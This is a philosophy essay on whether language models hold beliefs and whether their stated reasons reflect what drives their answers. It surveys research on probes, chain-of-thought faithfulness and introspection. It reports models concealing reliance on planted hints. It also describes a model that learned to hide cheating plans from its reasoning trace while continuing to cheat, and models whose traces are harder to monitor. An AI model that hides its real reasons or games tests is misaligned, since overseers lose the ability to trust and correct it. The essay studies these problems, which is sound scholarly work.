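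Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that we could interpret any set of such lists in many ways. The same is true of patterns of activity in Sita's brain, yet we do not conclude that she means nothing by her words. Their argument therefore depends on whether a model has internal states that represent bats and explain its use of the word.

Even if a language model has no mental content of its own, its words could have derived content. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. What she says is false, since Gödel proved it, but it is still about Peano, even though she knows nothing else about him. The name refers to him because of its history among other speakers, and the words in a model's training text have histories of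 this kind too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy at least has a concept of Peano, which she acquired from the website. Having a concept may matter for whether she is making a claim, but it seems too strict a condition for words to have a public meaning. If a traveller misses a train because a chatbot gave her the wrong time, she has still understood the chatbot's sentence.

Brandom's account of language suggests a different objection. To make a claim, on his account, is to undertake a commitment, and a model can produce the same sentences as a speaker without seeming to bear any responsibility for them. If Tom says that the shop is open at Christmas and it is shut, he may have to apologise, and his friends will trust him less. If a chatbot gives them the same wrong answer, they can only complain to the company that runs it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after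 a chatbot on its website misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, nevertheless think Brandom's theory suits language models, because it explains meaning by norms of use rather than starting from speakers' mental states. They look for those norms partly in the human ratings that shape a model's replies. The ratings resemble the adult's applause that teaches a child to say "orange" in Sellars's story. But the child grows up to correct other people and answer for what she says, whereas a model can withdraw a claim when a user points out a contradiction, then repeat the claim to the next user.

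The objection is a good reason to deny that models make assertions in Brandom's full sense. It does not rule out beliefs, since a dog can have beliefs without ever taking responsibility for a claim.

### Do the internal states represent the world?

A state represents something if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. Researchers can investigate what a state in a language model does by altering the model's internal activity and seeing what changes, which the resentful man's wife could not do with his brain.

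Grammar provides a simple example. "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from a model's internal activity whether the subject is singular or plural. Karim Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased this information from a model's activity and found that the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Millière and Buckner describe how to test whether a model has misrepresented the subject. Suppose a model writes "The key to the cabinets are" and the probe classifies the subject as plural. If shifting the activity towards "singular" makes the model write "is", that is good evidence that the model made the mistake because it had misrepresented the subject.

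Models can keep track of what words describe as well as their grammar. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Probes of the model's internal activity could identify what was on each of the 64 squares with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers changed this activity to represent a square as holding the other colour, the model's next moves suited the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein add that memory cannot explain the model's success, because a model trained on games with only three of the four possible opening moves played equally well after the fourth.

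Later researchers found that the model relies on many separate rules of thumb, some of which conflict. Its map of the board is therefore less orderly than it first seemed, but the model still uses it to choose moves.

Othello is a small world with fixed rules. Ordinary language models raise the further question of whether a state is about rain or only about the word "rain". Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that the second stage of training can make the state about rain itself. People rate replies partly for factual accuracy, so training preserves states that help the model get the facts right. Those states then have the function of tracking the world, in much Millikan's sense. This is a plausible account of how a model could misrepresent the weather and not just choose an unlikely word. It will not persuade anyone who thinks that all original content comes from phenomenal consciousness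 and that language models lack such consciousness.

### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

The Othello model's map affects only its next move, whereas a belief should affect many different things the believer says and does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models' answers fit together in this way.

The researchers gave nine models three tasks. In one, a model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce a higher average result. Each task had 500 cases, and they asked 16 questions about each. The table shows how someone who put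 a patient's chance of kidney disease at 12 per cent should answer.

| Question | Versions | Answer that fits a 12 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| What is the probability, as a number? | 1 | 0.12 |
| How likely is it, from "very unlikely" to "very likely"? | 1 | One of the two "unlikely" options |
| Which of five ranges contains the probability? | 1 | 7.49 to 13.02 per cent |
| Should the patient be screened? | 1 | It depends how bad it would be to miss a case |
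| Should the patient be screened, if the rule is to screen at 5, 10, 20 or 33.3 per cent? | 4 | Yes at 5 and 10, no at 20 and 33.3 |
| Would you accept a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not? | 4 | Yes for 19 and 9, no for 4 and 2 |
| Should the patient be screened, if missing a case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as bad as a needless screening? | 4 | Yes for 19 and 9, no for 4 and 2 |

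The bottom three rows present the same four problems in different ways. For example, a bet that wins nine points or loses one is worth taking if the chance of winning is above one in ten, so the bet matches the rule to screen at 10 per cent.

Smolin and Wilder supposed that behind a model's 16 answers about a case there was a single number, *z*, between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as its degree of belief. For each yes-or-no question they used the formula

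log-odds of "yes" = *a* + *b* × log-odds of *z*

The log-odds of a probability *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The numbers *a* and *b* are fixed for each question, and *b* is always positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. If *b* is large, the model switches abruptly from "no" to "yes" as *z* passes a threshold. The formula has to be this simple for the test to mean much, because with a flexible enough formula a single number could encode any behaviour.

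The researchers fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on others. They estimated *z* from a model's three judgments of probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. When one of the strongest models answered two cases differently, the predictions put them in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time (a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95), compared with half the time for guessing. The predictions also accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in these models' answers. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

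For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two of the three tasks and tested it on the third, or fitted it to two of the three ways of presenting the problem and tested it on the third. The probability that a model stated also predicted its decisions well. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90 per cent of the predictive success that the researchers got from using all the other answers.

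Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder still think it is useful to ascribe degrees of belief to these models, though not ones held directly as probabilities. People are inconsistent too, and many would turn down a bet at odds that match their own estimate because they dislike losing.

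If interpretationism is true, this is strong evidence that the best models have degrees of belief about patients, players and experiments. Each ascription predicts answers to new kinds of question, as Dennett required of an interpretation. It also meets Bennett's condition, since a single state explains many different responses. But interpretationists ascribe beliefs and desires together, and in most of the decisions the prompt specified the model's goal or what it stood to gain, so the study reveals little about what the models want. It also reveals little about whether they would keep a belief throughout a long task. The models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, so they may have formed the degree of belief while writing, much as the woman with the theatre tickets may have made up her mind about her marriage while talking to Freud.

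If interpretationism is false, the results don't settle whether the models have beliefs. A hospital could write a short program that calculates a risk score from a patient's age and blood pressure and compares it with whatever threshold the question sets. The program's decisions would fit a single number perfectly, but few people would say that it believed the patient was ill. The language models did far more, handling three unrelated subjects and working from ordinary prose. But Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models have beliefs. To answer the sceptic, we would have to look at what produces the models' responses.

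### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) proposed four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like, which Millière and Buckner summarise:

- Accuracy: the state should generally track the truth.
- Coherence: it should be logically consistent, so if it marks "It's raining" as true, it should mark "It's not raining" as false.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as the weather and capital cities.
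- Use: the model should rely on the state in producing its answers.

The accuracy condition allows false beliefs, but it requires the state to be accurate more often than not. Otherwise we would have no reason to say that the state marks statements as true rather than, say, surprising.

Early attempts to read such a state failed the coherence condition. Researchers had trained probes on simple true and false statements, and the probes seemed to distinguish them. In another paper from 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on negations of the same statements, and the probes did worse than chance. A probe that detected truth would have classified "Paris is not the capital of France" as false. These probes had apparently learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training examples, such as similarity to a plain sentence from Wikipedia.

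Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler (2024) explain in *Truth Is Universal* why a probe trained only on sentences without "not" can fail on sentences with it. In the models they studied, one pattern of activity separated true statements from false ones whether or not they contained "not". A second pattern also separated them, but its direction reversed for statements with "not". Training a probe only on sentences without "not" could not distinguish the two patterns. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence classified statements correctly about 94 per cent of the time. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) found evidence that models use such patterns. By changing a model's activity along such a pattern, they could make it treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

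Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) trained probes to read whole propositions, such as "Greg is a nurse", from a model's internal activity. The training texts were simple and repetitive, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In some tests a hidden instruction made the model answer incorrectly, yet the probes still recovered what the text had said about Greg. If the model has a belief about Greg in these cases, its answer does not reliably show what that belief is.

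A more recent method doesn't need a separate probe for each question. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained a language model to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in ordinary language. The trained model could report some facts that the other model had learned in extra training, even when those facts were absent from the text the other model was processing. This method is more flexible than a probe, but as with psychoanalysis, an interpreter that has learned to answer fluently may also be fluent when it is wrong. Researchers can at least check the answers when they chose the extra training themselves, as the hypnotist could when he had chosen the order.

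In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) sets a more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought log would record a system's most important propositional attitudes over time, including its beliefs, goals and suppositions. He argues that we need to know more than which concepts are active. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern in one of its models that responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But we cannot tell from the pattern alone whether the model represents the bridge as large, as closed or as somewhere to visit.

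Finding a whole proposition in a system also does not show that the system believes it. The system could believe that there has been an earthquake, want that to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers points out that probes are better suited to beliefs than to goals, because researchers train them by comparing internal activity with the facts.

The four conditions therefore look more achievable than in 2024, but most of this evidence concerns simple statements. A better test would be to look for Smolin and Wilder's *z* in a model's internal activity. If researchers could find *z* and raise it for a particular patient, and this made the model more likely to recommend screening, take the bets and call the disease probable, one internal state would have many of the effects of a belief.

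### How much is enough for belief?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) think that we can settle the question without examining a model's internal workings. In *Going Whole Hog*, they start from the observation that chatbots answer questions. They argue that answering a question is an intentional act guided by one's beliefs, so if chatbots really answer questions, they have beliefs and intentions. The argument is weakest in its assumption that chatbots literally answer questions. People also say that a cash machine refused to give them money, without meaning that it made a decision. Someone who doubts that a chatbot has beliefs can accept that answering requires them, and conclude that the chatbot only produces what would be an answer if a person had written it.

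In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a more modest view. They treat people's readiness to ascribe mental states to chatbots as evidence that chatbots have such states, though other considerations could outweigh it. They then examine two common attempts to outweigh this evidence.

One argument against attributing beliefs to language models points to their surprising failures. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, she probably doesn't understand arithmetic. Language models have likewise solved hard problems and then miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". But a model may receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters. In that case, the mistake has more to do with how the model receives the word than with how well it counts. People also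 make predictable mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many give a number without noticing that the question should have said Noah.

The other attempt explains a model's behaviour by its origins or its mechanism, such as the fact that it only multiplies tables of numbers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this is compatible with an explanation in terms of beliefs, just as an account of a person's neurons is. Such an explanation is also uninformative, because it would fit whatever the model did. They accept that this kind of argument works better against consciousness. The training text is full of people describing their experiences, which is enough to explain why a model would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything.

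They suggest that a model could have beliefs in a minimal sense, which they call "F-belief" after the philosopher Jerry Fodor. An F-belief is an internal state that has content and plays the causal role of a belief, but it may lack much of what goes with human beliefs, such as self-awareness.

Goldstein and Levinstein are convinced that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs. They think the most serious problem for attributing beliefs to models is that a small change in the wording of a question can produce very different answers. A state that guides behaviour under only one wording hardly counts as a belief. They find better evidence in agents, which are language models that can use tools such as web browsers and code editors. An agent may break a programming job into steps, write the code, run tests and change its plan when a test fails. It is natural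 to say the agent wants to finish the job and believes a certain file contains the error. But its goals come from the user's instructions, and it often starts each job with no memory of the last one. Training may also have left it with a patchwork of tendencies rather than a settled set of aims.

Smolin and Wilder's results make the problem of wording seem smaller, at least for the strongest models and for single decisions. The fact that agents take their goals from users is not a strong objection either, since an employee can adopt her manager's goal and have ordinary beliefs about how to achieve it.

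Chalmers thinks that part of the dispute is verbal, because a system may satisfy some notions of belief and not others. He recommends that researchers who want to avoid arguments about minds use "generalized propositional attitudes". Even a thermostat has these when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. If a model's answers to a question vary with the wording, he suggests treating this as what Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing". Crane's example of Sam, the art critic with a mediocre son, is a human case of this kind.

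Chalmers is right that the word itself matters little, but the comparison with a thermostat sets the standard for belief too low to be interesting. The dog qualified as a believer because the same state could guide many responses and a new scent could change it. The strongest language models seem to meet that standard for some contents, such as the claim that a certain patient probably has kidney disease. They can also combine what they represent in far more ways than a dog can. However, a dog has lasting needs of its own, so it is much easier to say what a dog wants than what a model wants.

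### Which thing would hold the belief?

When a person believes something, it is usually clear who believes it, but a language model's belief could belong to at least three things. The first is the network, which may be taking part in millions of conversations at once. The second is a single conversation, meaning the network together with the text so far. The third is the persona the network speaks as, such as a friendly assistant or a pirate.

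Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we should think of chatbots as playing characters. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions, in which a player thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object and answer consistently, but if the user regenerates its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, all compatible with its earlier replies. In that case it never had a particular object in mind, although the character it was playing claimed to have one. Models that write out hidden reasoning before they reply can now settle on an object first, but the example still shows that a chatbot's answers can be consistent without all coming from a single thought.

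An actor who plays Iago does not acquire Iago's beliefs, and we can find out what the actor believes by talking to him after the play. This is harder with a language model, because the helpful assistant that answers after a role-play is also a character that training produced. We can still check which contents persist across roles. If a user has a model play someone who thinks the Earth is flat, then ends the role-play and asks how to fly from Sydney to Santiago, the model will plan a route on a round Earth. The network therefore seems to represent the Earth as round, and the flat Earth belongs only to the character.

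However, role-play can affect a model's internal representations as well as its output. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2026) tracked the patterns of activity that separate factual from non-factual statements over the course of conversations. A model could represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happened mainly with statements related to the conversation, while general knowledge stayed much the same. The effect was much weaker when the text was clearly a science-fiction story. It seems that a model can represent a story as a story, but that a long conversation can also change what it treats as true.

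Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may produce a separate agent. A model that plays chess with a user on Tuesday has the goal of winning and no goal involving the poem it wrote for her on Monday. This would explain why the network as a whole seems so changeable. It also helps to answer an objection based on the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that anyone who has a belief must be able to change it in response to strong evidence. The weights do not change after training, so what they store cannot respond to a user's evidence. But the model's internal activity does respond. If a user tells the model during a game of Werewolf that a player has been exposed as the werewolf, its later answers will reflect this.

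Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's probabilities depend on what came earlier in the conversation. For 30 cases from each task, they had each of two weaker models write five separate pieces of reasoning, and asked it for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for a single case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model's answers after one piece of reasoning usually predicted its answers after another with some success, but less than when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning.

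What we should ascribe a belief to therefore depends on the belief's content. The information that Paris is the capital of France guides a model's answers in almost every conversation, so we can reasonably ascribe this belief to the network. A model may treat Jamie as probably the werewolf in one conversation but not in another with the same evidence, so this belief belongs to the conversation. A persona has beliefs of its own only if its answers are consistent across many conversations and differ from the network's answers in other roles. The network may have no single belief about Jamie, just as the resentful man's family, who all know who got the house, have no single belief about how he got it.

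## Do the reasons a language model gives match what moves it?

A language model that recommends screening a patient for kidney disease can also give reasons, such as the patient's age and blood pressure. Both may be good reasons to screen, but a good reason for doing something is not always the reason someone did it. Mina told her host she was leaving because of the ferry, but she left because of her former husband. To find out whether a model does something similar, we have to compare the reasons it gives with what produced its answer.

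Many current models write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Developers train them to do this because it helps with hard problems. The network predicts each word from the text before it, which includes the trace, so the trace can affect the answer. An explanation that a user asks for afterwards comes too late to have affected the answer.

Researchers call a trace or an explanation faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a readable trace can fail to be faithful. The network may compute an answer from the question alone and then write a justification. It may need the extra computation that writing more words provides, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or its choice of words may carry information that an ordinary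 reader wouldn't notice, like a message hidden in the first letter of each line.

### Planting a hint

The most common test is for invented justifications. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023, when they showed that models' explanations seldom mentioned cues that had biased their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a version on 12 publicly downloadable models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence. Another model then judged whether the first model's reasoning trace acknowledged relying on the hint.

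| Hint | Answers it changed | Trace acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in a previous conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

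Overall, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for larger models.

When a model changes its answer without mentioning the hint, sometimes the hint's content may not have influenced it. A model that is almost evenly split between two options may switch when anything in the wording changes. Such accidental switches would make up a larger share of the changed answers when a hint rarely works, and the hint about a previous conversation changed only about one answer in nine.

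The rates also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9 per cent under the first method but 97.3 per cent under a second, which accepted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor believes". So the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not say that they were deferring to him. Similarly, a student who writes "The professor says C, but let me work it out", and then works her way to C, has not given the professor's opinion as her reason.

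Users often see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) classified 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. In 55.4 per cent, the reasoning trace mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5 per cent. Mina's remark to her host is similar, since she knew why she was leaving but mentioned something else.

Models that work as agents also pick up information from emails and files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with material that revealed the user's politics or other leanings. The material was either a summary or raw emails or notes from which the model had to infer the preference, and it arrived in the user's message or as the result of a software tool. For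 answers that went along with the preference, they measured how often the reasoning trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it.

In all 15 models, the traces recorded this decision less often when the material came through a tool, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. For one model, the rate was 77 percentage points lower with a tool. But a low rate matters less if the model seldom follows the preference, so the researchers also calculated

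unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of their traces record the decision, the unrecorded influence is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. Unrecorded influence was higher for tools in every model, by 3 to 21 percentage points. Telling the models to give the source of everything relevant narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four.

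### What a missing hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out differs from misreporting it. No short text could describe everything that happens in a network, so a trace may be incomplete without being false. In the three small models they tested first, at least 80 per cent of the traces failed to acknowledge a hint that had changed the answer. To see whether the hint had still worked through the trace, they mixed questions and traces from runs with and without it. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer,

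effect through the trace = *p*(question without hint, trace written with hint) − *p*(question without hint, trace written without hint)

effect that bypasses the trace = *p*(question with hint, trace written without hint) − *p*(question without hint, trace written without hint)

The professor hint's effect through the trace was above zero for every model and question set, even though these traces did not mention the professor.

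Something similar happens to people. A judge at a flower show hears that a colleague admires a rose, then notices its colour and shape and gives it first prize. When she explains her decision, she mentions the colour and shape, which did affect it, but not the colleague's opinion, which made her look for them. Her account is incomplete and would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether she had judged independently.

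Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. When one model had 16 attempts at each question with the professor hint, at least one trace acknowledged the professor in nearly 90 per cent of cases. With hints in tags or in patterns of black squares, extra attempts made little difference for the small models. Lack of space may therefore explain some of the omissions, but not all of them.

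*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It compared reasoning traces in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. These traces were 96 per cent as similar to each other as traces that led to the same answer, and only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly when its answer did. Reasoning that fits either answer can hardly explain why the model gave one rather than the other. But an overall measure of similarity can miss a single decisive word, such as "not".

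Traces may also become less informative as models improve. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that traces from GPT-6 Astra were substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. It also reported that the model could complete far more tasks without writing a trace, and was better at controlling what it wrote in one. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its traces remained legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in more powerful models. These companies use different tests, so we cannot compare their results directly.

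### Carrying the one

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with the computation inside it. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and traced how groups of internal features affected one another. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the one.

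The explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, but not the way the model added them. The model had presumably learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and learned to add in a different way. Similarly, a fluent English speaker may invent a rule for when to say "the" and break it in her next sentence. The addition case is a single example from an older model, and Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

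Nisbett and Wilson thought that people, like the shoppers who praised identical stockings, often explain their own choices the way a stranger would explain them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 language models do the same.

They treated an explanation as a guide to what the model would do next. Suppose a model says that a patient has heart disease and that his age decided the matter. Anyone who reads this should be better at guessing the model's answer about a similar but younger patient. Mayne and colleagues had five other models make such guesses for 7,000 pairs of cases, with and without the explanations, and calculated

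gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent of the possible improvement. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five guessers to the wrong answer. In one example, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose going straight on, and its explanation was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose swerving.

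The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Another model could therefore have supplied most of what was useful in them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from introspection, partly because models may say what users want to hear. The small advantage is some evidence that models have at least a little self-knowledge.

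Human confabulation is a better comparison for the explanations a model gives after answering than for the traces it writes beforehand. P.S. explained the shovel after he had pointed to it, so his explanation could not have affected his choice, but a trace can lead a model to its answer even if it omits what shaped the trace. Researchers can also rerun a model with one thing changed, which they cannot do with a shopper.

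### Can a model detect its own states?

Researchers can test self-knowledge more directly by planting a state in the model and asking about it. They first record the model's pattern of activity for a concept, such as bread. Then they ask the model whether it notices an injected thought, and add the pattern to its activity while it answers.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) distinguishes detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. A model that always said "yes" would be right whenever there was an injection, so its "yes" answers are evidence of detection only if it says "yes" less often when the researchers have injected nothing. A model might also say "bread" just because the injected pattern makes that word more likely. Detection rates depended heavily on the concept. The model detected 242 of the 500 concepts at least 32 per cent of the time and the other 258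 less often.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the test to Anthropic's Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best, detected and named the injected concept in about a fifth of trials under the most favourable settings. The released models almost never reported an injection when there was none. Models that had not yet been trained as assistants detected injections no more often than their false alarms would explain. In Sellars's myth, Dick also needs training before he can report his thoughts, but Jones rewards him for correct reports, whereas nobody seems to have trained these models to detect injections.

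Another experiment in the same work resembles choice blindness. The researchers put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But if they had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activity, it was more likely to say that it had meant the word and to invent a reason for it. So the model's answer seems to have depended on its earlier internal activity as well as the text, which led it to confabulate when that activity had been altered.

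Other models can detect a change without correctly identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), a Qwen model and a Llama model detected many injections but often named the wrong concept, frequently guessing "apple". Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 trials and Llama gave none in 50, although Qwen's result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly one in ten. A person can likewise feel that she is in a bad mood and be wrong about what she is upset about.

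Models may also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation. Its internal activity contained clear signs of the injection, but these faded in the last layers. When the model was first given a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. The document also helped it identify which of nine concepts had been injected. Its guesses carried 1.05 bits of information about the right concept, up from 0.61, though perfect guesses would have carried about 3.2.

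These results are evidence that language models have a limited ability to report their internal states. They are weaker evidence that models can report their reasons, because noticing a planted idea of bread is much easier than knowing which of several considerations determined an answer.

### Turning internal activity into text

Models' reports of their own states are unreliable, so researchers have built tools to examine those states. The simplest is the logit lens. A network's last step turns its activity into a probability for each possible next word, and the logit lens applies this step to activity from earlier layers. Zaman and Srivastava used it on reasoning traces that did not contain words related to the hint, such as "professor". Those words were still among the five most likely at some points inside the network, often where the trace contained "however" or began a numbered step.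 The hint was apparently active while the model was writing reasons that did not mention it.

Other tools describe a model's internal activity in phrases and sentences. In *Patchscopes* (2024), Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues copied part of a model's internal activity into a second run, where a prompt led the model to put that activity into words. Activation oracles, which are more recent, answer questions about another model's activity. Researchers can test either kind of description by changing the activity and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as they would expect if the description were correct.

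### Is there an algorithmic unconscious?

Boisnard (2026), in *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, argues that language models have an unconscious, though not one that contains repressed desires. He means a set of influences that shape a model's output, that the model cannot examine, and that show up as symptoms. His main example is the way programs split text into pieces before a network processes it. These programs split Arabic sentences into 1.6 to nearly 4 times as many pieces as equivalent English ones, which makes Arabic more expensive to process and may lead to worse answers. Boisnard thinks this unconscious is more radical than Freud's, because nothing like psychoanalysis could ever make it conscious.

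Freud thought that the woman with the theatre tickets had an unconscious thought about her marriage, which could be true or false. The procedure that divides Arabic words is not unconscious in this sense, because it has no content. It affects what a model does without representing anything as true. Similarly, a short-sighted man's eyesight affects what he notices, but it is not an unconscious belief.

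An unmentioned hint is a better candidate for an unconscious mental state. When a model changes its answer to C without mentioning the professor, the information that he favours C may be guiding the answer, as the hypnotist's order guided the man when he opened his umbrella. If the model's states are mental, this state fits what Wakefield calls the descriptive unconscious, which requires only that a mental state is not conscious. But a model's ability to mention a hint doesn't show that the model is conscious of it, so it is safer to call the hint's influence unreported than unconscious.

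Boisnard claims that a model cannot examine its own workings. This is too strong if it means that a model can never report them, since some models have detected injected concepts in experiments. But those experiments don't settle whether a model can be phenomenally conscious of its workings. Searle would add that a state that cannot become conscious has no content, and so is not an unconscious mental state.

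Boisnard also describes safety training and filters as "normative repression", although he accepts that they work differently from repression in Freud's theory. A filter that blocks a reply is more like newspaper censorship, because the blocked reply need not have any further influence. A closer parallel to repression comes from an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), who penalised a model in training when its trace revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the plan out of the trace and often went on cheating.

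In that case the penalty changed what the model wrote more than what it did, as repression is supposed to do. But repression also requires a conflict, like that of the dreamer who offered her "service" at the military hospital and would have disowned her wish. The researchers imposed the penalty on the model, and there is no evidence that its plan conflicted with anything it accepted about itself. Without such a conflict, the model learned to leave the plan out of what it wrote rather than repressing it.

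### What would make a reason the model's own?

We can judge whether a stated reason justifies an answer without knowing what caused the answer. If a trace contains a valid proof, the theorem is true even if the network reached its conclusion in some other way. But on Davidson's view, the model gave its answer for that reason only if the reason also caused the answer in the right way.

Boghossian's taking condition also requires the model to take its premises to support its conclusion. A trace full of "so" and "therefore" is weak evidence that it does, since the model could have learned to write these words without accepting any connection between the premises and the conclusion. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the validity of a trace can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is correct, and that training on invalid or even nonsensical traces can improve a model's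 performance. The experiments described here have neither found nor ruled out an internal state of taking premises to support a conclusion, so on Boghossian's account it remains open whether models reason.

Other accounts of inference concern how one state leads to another. Millière and Buckner use Nicholas Shea's distinction between steps that depend on particular contents and steps that follow a general procedure. A model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has learned something specific to those words. If a model can infer "q" from "p" and "if p, then q", whatever the sentences are about, it is using a general procedure. Using such a procedure is also part of what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require for a bare inferential transition.

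Some evidence suggests that networks can learn general procedures. Yiwei Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on short programs in which one variable might get its value from a second, which got its value from a third. The network first relied on shallow shortcuts but later learned to follow the chain whatever the names and values were. Language models can also develop a general mechanism for syllogisms, though Geonhee Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a model's knowledge of the world can override it. People have the same weakness and accept an invalid argument more readily if they believe its conclusion.

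On these accounts, researchers could test whether blood pressure was the model's reason for recommending screening by changing how the network represents the patient's blood pressure. If the recommendation changed as a change in blood pressure would justify, and did so for many patients, they would have good evidence that blood pressure was the reason, even if the model had mentioned only the patient's age.
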